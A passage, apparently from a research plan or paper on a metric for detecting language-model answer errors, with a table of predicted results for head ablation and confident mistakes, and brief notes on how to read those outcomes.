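| Familiar associations | The metric still helps when the model is confidently wrong | It helps only when token entropy is already high |
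| Removing selected heads | The effect is clearly larger than for random heads in the same layers | The effects are similar |

A gain that appears only within one dataset could still be useful to someone who has labelled answers from the same source as the answers they want to check. If selected and random heads had similar effects, that would count against a causal claim, but the metric could still help flag wrong answers.
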